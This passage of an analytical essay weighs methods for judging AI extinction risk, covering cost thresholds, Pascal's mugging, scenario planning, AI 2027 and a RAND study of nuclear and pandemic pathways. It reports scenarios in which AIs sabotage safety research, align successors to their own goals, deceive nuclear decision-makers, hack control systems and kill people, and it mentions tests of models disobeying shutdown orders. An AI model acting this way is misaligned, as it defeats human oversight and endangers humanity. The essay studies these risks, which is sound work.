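The blogger Scott Alexander describes a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*: concluding that a situation will turn out fine because nobody has any idea how it will go. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that "We should take the plunge."

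Alexander looks for a version of the argument that works. One version is that the base rate is low, since so few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, an event with no base rate. Attempts to construct a base rate for AI give opposite answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, but on Alexander's rather loose reading of the fossil record, about a dozen human species each wiped out a less intelligent predecessor. Another version gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anyone can change that figure by splitting the outcomes more finely. The remaining version is that whatever lacks proof has a probability of zero. Against this, Alexander recalls doctors who said there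 was no evidence that the new coronavirus passed between people, at a time when nobody had studied the question.

Cowen's conclusion differs slightly from the one Alexander attributes to him. Cowen recommends going ahead, which can be sensible even when the outcome is unknown, if stopping would be bad enough. But then the argument depends on how bad stopping would be, and ignorance about the future adds nothing to the argument.

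The opposite step, from "nobody knows" to "it will be a disaster", is just as bad. Alexander says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a probability of 50%. This rule seems to support people who are worried about AI. But consider three claims, that AI will kill everyone, that it will kill some people but not everyone, and that it will kill nobody. Exactly one of these is true, but the rule gives each of them 50%, which adds up to 150%. The rule's answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander found in counting the starship's outcomes. He doesn't base his own estimate of 33% on the rule, and says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.

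A more modest inference goes from "nobody knows" to "take precautions". *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving warrants urgent investigation and precautions. This argument is better than either of the others because it draws a conclusion about what to do. But it no longer starts from pure ignorance, since somebody has to defend the 1%, and it supports only precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

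### What each mistake would cost

Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first nuclear explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

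The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that figure and could be wrong about it too. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), adds that scientists make such decisions long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her cases, different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting more of the borderline slides as cancer means missing fewer real tumours but raising more false alarms. Someone assessing extinction scenarios faces similar borderline cases at each step of a pathway. The stakes affect only how much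 evidence is enough, and neither Rudner nor Douglas says that a hypothesis is more likely to be true because it is frightening.

A short calculation makes the idea precise. Let p be the probability of extinction if nobody takes a certain measure, and L the loss if it happens. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. Suppose the measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk. The expected loss with the measure is then C + (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth taking if this is smaller than pL:

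C + (1 − r)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, and dividing by rL gives the threshold:

p > C/(rL)

If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use, L is $80,000 trillion. A research programme that costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk is then worthwhile if p is above 0.1/(0.01 × 80,000), or 1 in 8,000. For a long halt to AI development that costs $100 trillion (a little less than the world's annual output) and removes 10% of the risk, the threshold is 100/(0.1 × 80,000), or 1 in 80. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 should therefore pay for the research and oppose the halt. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would justify both.

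These figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If other countries ignored the halt, so that it removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold would rise to 12.5%, and an estimate of 10% would no longer justify it. If the halt made extinction more likely, no value of p could justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions may increase the risk is therefore a claim about r. C must also include what people lose by waiting, such as the lives that a delayed medicine would have saved. The threshold compares a measure only with doing nothing, so a measure that passes may still be a poor choice if another with a lower C would remove as much of the risk.

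Even so, 1 in 80 is far from proof, and the RAND hypothesis requires conclusive proof. A scenario could fail that test and still justify an expensive measure. Andreessen's request for extraordinary proof therefore makes more sense as a standard for believing that AI will kill everyone than for spending money to guard against it.

### Pascal's mugging

The formula is awkward because the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Some people count among the losses everyone who would have lived later if humanity had survived. If that makes L a million times larger, the threshold for the halt falls from 1 in 80 to 1 in 80 million, and hardly anyone could be sure enough of safety to oppose the halt.

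Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but he maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet once the mugger has raised the reward enough to outweigh the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the fear of extinction. If extinction is unfathomably bad, they say, it must be everybody's top priority all the time. They add that even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify draconian measures, so they want to know where such percentages come from.

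The most direct reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the probability of extinction isn't tiny. People reasonably insure their houses against fires far less likely than 1 in 80. The reply works for anyone who can defend an estimate of 1% or more, but not for someone who argues only that the chance can't be exactly zero.

Another reply is to limit the loss, for instance by counting only people now alive, as in the calculation above. The threshold then can't fall below a definite figure. But this implies that the end of all future generations adds nothing to the badness of eight billion deaths, which many people find hard to accept. The economist Robin Hanson suggested adjusting the probability instead. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the more people a mugger claims to have in his power, the less likely his story is. That may answer someone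 who claims to be saving quadrillions of future people, but it does little to answer a warning about the present population, because the number of people alive now is large enough to matter without exaggeration.

Some people would ignore probabilities below a cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he estimated to be roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But whether a danger falls below the cutoff depends on the period considered. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day is far below Buffon's cutoff, but its chance of occurring within thirty years is about 1%.

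The most useful reply for an assessor seems to be that bare possibilities come in opposing pairs. Pascal can imagine a mugger who rewards him for handing over his wallet, and he can just as easily imagine a stranger who rewards him for keeping it. Without evidence favouring one story, the enormous rewards on each side give him no reason to do anything. Similarly, someone can imagine that a halt to AI development prevents extinction, or that it hands the technology to a reckless government that then causes extinction. Breaking the tie requires some evidence about whether the measure would raise or lower the risk. Huge stakes alone are still no reason to dismiss a warning. That rule would also have dismissed warnings about asteroids, and astronomers turned out to be able to estimate how often large ones strike.

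### Showing safety within a margin

Drug regulators use equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and sets exactly how much evidence is enough. If a company could show that its generic drug works like the original just by failing to find a difference, it would have an incentive to run a small, careless trial. Equivalence testing removes this incentive by reversing the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the difference is unacceptable until the data show that it lies within a stated margin.

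To win approval for a typical generic pill in the United States, a company gives volunteers the copy and the original at different times and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two averages must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The company therefore has to reject two null hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the copy delivers less than 80% as much as the original, and that it delivers more than 125%. A trial that finds a ratio of 95%, with an interval from 88% to 103%, passes. A smaller trial with an interval from 75% to 133% fails even if it finds a ratio of exactly 100%, because its data can't rule out an unacceptable difference.

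Regulators can use the same logic for harm. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration told makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of heart attacks and similar events was below 1.8. A company could not meet this requirement just by saying it had noticed no extra heart attacks. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval.

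*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds a regulator sets. The evidence would cover their models and company practices, such as information security and emergency preparation. This could work for harms that a regulator can count, but there is no agreed margin for extinction and no way to measure whether a developer has stayed within one.

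Russell has suggested a margin of around 1 in 100 million per year. In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he says that the human race would accept a risk of that size, and that nothing the heads of AI companies say suggests the actual risk is anywhere near so low. The figure is his judgement of what people would accept, and no government has adopted it. With 8 billion people alive, it means an expected 80 deaths a year, while road accidents kill more than a million. Russell's margin is also far stricter than the cost calculation. It allows a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction over ten years, whereas the halt in the earlier example was worth its cost only if the chance was above 1 in 80. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the technology would be forbidden under Russell's margin but allowed under the cost calculation.

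Even if everyone accepted Russell's margin, nobody could run the trial. When an event has never occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n. Using this method to show that the annual risk is under 1 in 100 million would take 300 million years without an extinction, with the same AI systems in use throughout, and our species is only roughly 300,000 years old. Unlike a drug trial, it would also have no comparison group, because there is only one humanity.

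Makers of generic drugs can measure blood concentration instead of patients' recovery, because pharmacologists have good reason to think that the same ingredient at the same concentration will have the same effect. AI developers can also measure substitutes, such as how often a model in a simulated test disobeys an instruction to shut down. But no one has established how to convert that rate into a probability of extinction. Even if a developer proved that its model disobeys less than once in 10,000 tries, a regulator wouldn't know whether the risk of extinction was within Russell's margin or a million times above it.

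## Choosing which scenarios to examine

A single scenario could refute the RAND hypothesis, so an assessor should look for the deadliest she can find, however unlikely, and worry about the ones she leaves out. Vermeer's team examined three scenarios, involving nuclear war, engineered pandemics and geoengineering. Whether three are enough depends on what the scenarios are for.

### Where scenario analysis came from

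Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, made scenarios a tool of policy research. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wrote out imaginary ones step by step to find the points where someone would have to make a decision. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn insisted that these outcomes were different and that policy could affect which one happened, although many people lumped them all together as the end of the world.

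In the same book, Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function would be to destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He used it as a thought experiment rather than a prediction, asking what would be wrong with a deterrent that was cheap, frightening and certain to work. He concluded that nobody could control it well enough.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, wanted to change how managers understood the present. He separated what recent events had already settled from what was still open. After heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, for example, anyone can predict that floods will reach the cities downstream within days. Wack thought a sharp rise in oil prices was also coming, because the exporting countries had little reason to keep increasing production, though he could not say when.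 He presented this to Shell's managers as one of several futures, and prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

Shell still publishes scenarios in sets, and so do climate researchers. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts these sets with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that follows a single sequence of events in AI.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed robust decision making, a method for problems of "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each one matters. The analyst starts with a proposed plan instead of a prediction. She runs the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, picks out the runs in which it fails and looks for what they have in common. Then she changes the plan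 and tries again. When RAND researchers tested a southern Californian water agency's plan this way, it did badly mainly when the climate became drier, less rain reached the groundwater and imported supplies shrank, all at once. The agency could prepare for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was.

This method needs a model that is at least roughly right, and nobody has one for an AI catastrophe. People who write AI scenarios are therefore closer to Kahn's position than to Lempert's.

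### Forecasts, explorations, worst cases and threats

Four kinds of account go by the name of scenario, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Kind | Question | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will probably happen, and by when? | A probability, which later events can score |
| Exploratory scenario | What could happen, and what would follow from it? | A list of decisions, weak points and early signs to watch for |
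| Worst case | How bad could it get? | A stress test for a plan, or a ceiling on the harm if the analyst can show that nothing worse is possible |
| Threat assessment | Who could do this, would they want to, and how exposed are the targets? | Priorities for defence against particular actors |

The RAND hypothesis concerns a worst case. Although it uses the word "threat", Vermeer's team did only half of a threat assessment, because they set aside the question of what an AI would want. Describing a worst case also doesn't establish how likely it is, but readers often assume a probability anyway. Worried readers treat a described disaster as a prediction, and sceptics judge an exploratory scenario wrong when its dates pass without the events it describes.

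### Plausible is not the same as probable

A scenario can be entirely plausible and still very improbable. Nothing rules out 4, 11, 19, 23, 35 and 42 as next week's winning lottery numbers, and everybody knows how they could be drawn, but the chance is one in millions. Judging a scenario's probability requires comparing it with everything else that might happen instead, whereas its plausibility depends only on its contents.

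The philosopher Gregor Betz, writing in 2010 about climate predictions, asked how to justify claims about what is merely possible. Researchers have shown that some outcomes are possible, meaning consistent with everything known, and have ruled out others, but many remain unsettled. An analyst who counts only demonstrated possibilities will miss dangers that nobody has modelled yet, but one who counts everything that hasn't been ruled out must include every fantasy that is hard to disprove. Betz recommends reporting demonstrated and unsettled possibilities separately. The engineered pandemic that the RAND researchers could not rule out is an unsettled possibility.

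Judgements of plausibility also depend on who makes them. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin (2014) compare plausibility and probability as guides to scenario work, and warn that searching for plausible scenarios can leave an audience comfortable with what it already believes. In 1972, most oil executives did not think a sudden jump in oil prices was plausible.

An analyst can test a scenario's plausibility rather than rely on intuition. She can compare its quantities with physical limits, such as how much of a gas the world's factories could make in ten years. She can check for contradictions, such as an AI that stays hidden while it builds thousands of factories. She can also look for a precedent, an experiment or a calculation that supports each step. She should ask how other people would respond, because many scenarios work only if no government reacts. Then she can ask specialists to show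 that the scenario would fail. If they can't, it is plausible, but its probability is still unknown.

### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, nearly automates all of its programming in early 2027. China steals OpenBrain's model, which intensifies its race with the United States. The AIs speed up AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. OpenBrain staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

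If the committee votes to race on, the AIs align their successors to their own goals instead of human ones. They fill the world with robots that build more robots, and kill people with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AIs, though it can't be sure that it has. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland says the team tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but had trouble producing one that seemed realistic. That difficulty is better evidence of the team's assumptions than of what the world is like.

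*AI 2027* is partly a forecast and partly an exploration. Lifland says the team wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For instance, they gave the AIs one specific set of goals, which he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They accepted that such details made the scenario less likely, because they thought a vague story would give other people nothing to disagree with.

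Specific dates also let people check the story. The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. When they started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task was 2027, meaning he thought it was as likely as not to arrive by then. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively, and The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

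AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it had never been confident of 2027, and that newspapers had compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median in a new one. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and each of the next ten years 8% would call 2027 the most likely year, but their median would be 2032.

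Then the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in their story. At 75% of that speed, automated programming would arrive in mid-2027. They judged their section on early 2026 "very on-point" but found more misses in the next section. China had not merged its AI projects as they had described, and survey results meant to track how much the public thinks about AI had not changed as they expected.

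This is a better record than most sceptics of such stories would have predicted, even after allowing for self-grading. But it covers only the first two years of the plot. Finding that AI companies are nearly on schedule gives an assessor some evidence about when powerful AI might arrive, but none about whether it could kill everyone in 2030.

### A list sorted by intent

A single story also leaves out every other way that things could go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) instead lists and classifies scenarios involving AI in which all or almost all humans are killed. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask, "But how?"

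Assessors first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, they classify it by whether the intent was that of a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. A scenario that fits several classes goes in the earliest of them. An omnicide still counts as intentional if the killer meant to kill only some people, by analogy with a legal doctrine that treats bystanders' deaths in a murder as murder.

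Critch and Tsimerman are right that these five classes cover every omnicide, because the classes follow from the definitions. They illustrate each class with only one story, though, and refuting that story wouldn't rule out the whole class. Even if drone armies could not wipe out humanity, states might still do it in some other way. Classifying scenarios by intent also does little to help someone check physical limits, since a company, a terrorist and an AI could all use the same virus. Vermeer's team sorted their scenarios by physical means, so the two lists complement each other.

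Most of the stories stop short of extinction. In the unintentional one, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland and "most remaining humans" starve. In the story about states, automated retaliation escalates into a war that kills almost all humans. In another, a robotics company releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own employees, so there are survivors by design. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse in a simulated world until their plan works, but the plan is never described. Only the story about an AI's intent ends with something close to the death of everyone, when the AIs start harvesting all living things, including the remaining people, as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman also deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so their list covers every way of killing nearly everyone but not every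 way humanity could end.

An assessor can guarantee that a list of physical means is complete only by adding an entry for "anything else", and people are bad at judging how much belongs there. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". The researchers showed another group the same diagram with several major causes removed. That group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put about 14%. An assessor who has worked carefully through three scenarios may likewise feel that little remains.

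### A partition of the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists the ways humanity could survive rather than the ways it could go extinct. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

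AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become powerful enough, people might survive because its goals give it no reason to destroy them (alignment) or because they can reliably detect and disable any system that tries (oversight). Each scenario has its own difficulty. For instance, a ban has to hold for a very long time in a race that no country or company can stop alone, and oversight has to be nearly perfect because small risks add up over the centuries.

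The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If t, c, a and o are the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, then

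P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

They work this out for five imaginary people.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
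| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that to keep it at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail.

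Two of their figures are wrong. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, they put the chance of doom between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). They also say that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is the pessimist's chance of destruction that is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34.4%.

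The total also depends on how many layers there are. An undecided person who gives each of four layers 50% gets 6.25%. Treating the two plateaus as one layer would give her 12.5%, and using eight layers would give her 0.4%. Scott Alexander found the same fault in counting possible outcomes, and only evidence about each layer can fix it. The paper gives reasons for doubting each of the four, but it offers the numbers as illustrations.

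"Doom" in these calculations is also much broader than extinction. It includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The calculations cover a few thousand years. They leave out the possibility that AI becomes powerful, has harmful goals, escapes oversight and attacks, but some people survive. If people had an even chance of surviving such an attack, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25% to about 3% for extinction in the strict sense. Vermeer's intuition that people are too adaptable and dispersed to wipe out is about this possibility.

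The authors say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive. It does make sceptics state their assumptions. But the chances of survival and destruction have to add up to 100% whichever an assessor describes first, so changing the description can't by itself make either more likely.

### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a scenario requires ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the scenario probably won't happen even though each step is very likely. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all ten falls to about 3%.

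People rarely feel that adding details to a scenario can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were roughly three times as high, although a break in relations with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe. Readers of *AI 2027* face the same temptation to find a scenario more believable because it is more detailed.

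Sceptics who multiply steps in this way sometimes forget that there are other pathways to extinction. The chance of extinction is the chance that at least one pathway completes all its steps. If ten independent pathways each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 25%. A good estimate has to account for both the steps in each pathway, which sceptics tend to focus on, and the number of pathways, which worried people tend to focus on.

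Some details of a scenario do not make its ending less likely. The 10% or 20% chance that Lifland gave to particular goals would matter a great deal if only those goals led to disaster. But he thinks AIs with other wrong goals would also end up in control. If he is right, an assessor should use the chance of wrong goals of any kind. Before multiplying probabilities, she should check whether removing each detail would change the ending.

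A story made up only of likely events would itself be unlikely. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance in any month. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such shock over five years is about 84%. He thinks *AI 2027* should probably have contained more surprises.

These calculations all assume that the steps are independent, which is seldom true in practice. One reason is that a single unknown can affect every step. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI is so capable that it completes each step 99% of the time, and an even chance that it manages only 81%. Each step still has a 90% chance on average, but the chance of completing all ten is now 51% instead of 35%. Dependence can also lower the chance of completing all ten. If the first three steps alert governments, and this cuts the chance of each later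 step to 70%, it drops to about 6%.

Whether outcomes are independent matters most at the end of an extinction scenario. If twenty isolated communities each have a 90% chance of being wiped out, and their fates are independent, the chance that none survives is about 12%. If one cause decides all their fates, such as whether an AI can make drones that search the whole planet, that chance could be as high as 90%. An assessor who relies on the number and variety of human refuges therefore has to ask whether anything could reach all of them in the same way.

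### What authors leave unsaid

The steps a scenario leaves out can matter more than those it includes. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to find such hidden assumptions. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only in passing left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

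The reviewers found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humanity and measure its progress by games and tests, as if success in these showed general ability. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and assume that these will appear as algorithms improve. Authors often switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence without defining it. Calculated dates and probabilities are common, and in the reviewers' view they make guesses look precise. Almost no paper discusses the chips, electricity, money, companies and politics that any future AI would depend on. In one of the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical and economic limits will slow the growth of AI's abilities.

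The review ends with a checklist for any such scenario. Does it define AI by properties that nobody can observe? Does it assume steady or explosive growth, and why? Who owns the machines, and who regulates them? Does the author gain anything from the alarm? These are good questions, and an assessor could also ask them about reassuring scenarios.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Bareis and colleagues call the futures in these papers speculative "wishful-worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. But weak arguments don't make those futures implausible, and the reviewers themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove them. They also give few counts, so a reader can't tell how many of the 81 papers share each assumption. Their databases exclude the books, blogs and reports in which much of the debate takes place, a limit they partly acknowledge. *AI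 2027* appeared after their search and is accompanied by separate forecasts of computing power and security. The worried side can also drop the assumption about consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system can cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, because the danger depends on what it can do, what people let it do and which safeguards surround it.

### An argument for every step

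Once an assessor has chosen her scenarios, the most useful method for examining them is Sienicki and Sienicki's. They divide a pathway to extinction into steps and require a separate argument, from evidence or theory, that each step leads to the next. In their example, a dangerous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and whatever might have preserved or restored humanity then fails too. They don't claim that every disaster follows this order. Some steps may happen together, and people could gradually lose control of their future without any sudden disaster.

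Research supports some of these causal links better than others. Studies of power grids and other networks show how a local failure can spread through systems that depend on each other. They don't show that such a failure could kill everyone, and historical disasters have always left survivors. Anyone arguing that a scenario would cause extinction has to explain why people in scattered places and very different circumstances would all fail to adapt. Someone who argues that safeguards would prevent extinction likewise has to show that they wouldn't fail together, since five safeguards that all rely on the same communications network offer little more protection than one.

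Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of surviving it. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E extinction, and Q the chance that humanity avoids extinction if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers extinction without any such catastrophe, perhaps through a slow fall in births. The equation comes without numbers, but an invented example shows why an assessor needs all of it. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and humanity would survive 90% of such catastrophes, the risk of extinction through catastrophe is 1%. If a new safeguard then prevented most of the milder catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe might fall to 2%, but humanity might survive only 60% of those that remained. Anyone who looked only at Q would think the safeguard had made things more dangerous, although the risk of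 extinction through catastrophe would have fallen to 0.8%.

*AI 2027* only partly meets this rule. It has supporting forecasts on computing power, timing, the speed of AI's improvement, the AIs' goals and security, so other people can challenge the arguments for its early steps. None of those forecasts covers the killing. Lifland says the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and he describes the weapon as killing "most of the humans or almost all the humans". The published story covers the step from near-extinction to extinction in half a sentence, in which drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

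## Checking scenarios against physical limits: the RAND study

The RAND study is mainly about the step from near-extinction to extinction, which *AI 2027* covers in half a sentence. Vermeer's team wanted to know whether anyone would survive if an AI did as much harm as it could. They investigated this largely by comparing quantities, such as the number of warheads in the world and the number of people who would survive a disease.

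The RAND team chose to study nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Scientists have researched all three for decades for reasons unrelated to AI, so an assessor can check the team's figures against those of other researchers.

The study was an analysis on paper, though The Sociable calls it a wargame, and its reasoning in each case has two parts. The first is what engineers call a bounding calculation. For example, if releasing all the water in a reservoir at once would leave a town's upper streets dry, the people who live there are safe however the dam might break. Vermeer's team similarly assumed that an imaginary AI had a great deal of destructive power and asked whether anybody would survive. Where they couldn't show that somebody would, they went on to the second part and asked what the AI would have to do to cause that much destruction.

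A bound like this is attractive when nobody can predict a superintelligent attacker's plans, because the attacker can't add water to the reservoir by being clever. But the bound applies only to that reservoir, and only if someone has measured the water correctly.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team supposed that an AI had somehow gained the ability to launch them all, and considered deaths from the explosions, radioactive fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail.

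The explosions would fall far short of killing everyone. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, roughly 12,000 for each warhead. Even a large warhead destroys buildings and starts fires over a few hundred square kilometres at most. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Nuclear winter is harder to bound. Vermeer argues that even if an AI detonated its weapons over the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the scientific literature and reports disagreement about whether people would survive an impact of that size. If they would, they could presumably also survive a smaller amount of ash, and Vermeer's argument works. If they wouldn't, the amount needed to kill everyone might be well below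 what the asteroid produced, and the comparison can't show whether a nuclear war would produce that much.

Climate models give a better reason to expect survivors. In the most pessimistic estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, which might leave about 3 billion alive. Another group of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says people who call nuclear war an existential risk do so "carelessly", although he also describes its consequences as highly uncertain. These two claims are consistent if even the worst defensible outcome leaves survivors.

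The team also considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people making those decisions, with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with falsified signals and technical data. Or it might break into the control systems. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, points out that the report treats deception and break-ins as serious risks. The team didn't count them as extinction threats because they had concluded that a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. Their conclusion that there was "no plausible way" they could find for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons therefore depends much more on the physics of smoke in a nuclear winter than on launch safeguards.

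The nuclear finding also depends on the size of today's arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, nearly six times as many as now. In the geoengineering scenario, the team assumed the AI could organise factories on an enormous scale, but in the nuclear scenario they limited it to existing warheads. An AI with that much industrial power could presumably have more warheads made, and the team's figures don't set an upper limit on what it could do with them.

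### Pathogens

The size of a stockpile doesn't limit how many people a disease can kill, because pathogens reproduce. But past epidemics have always left survivors. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. He knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction.

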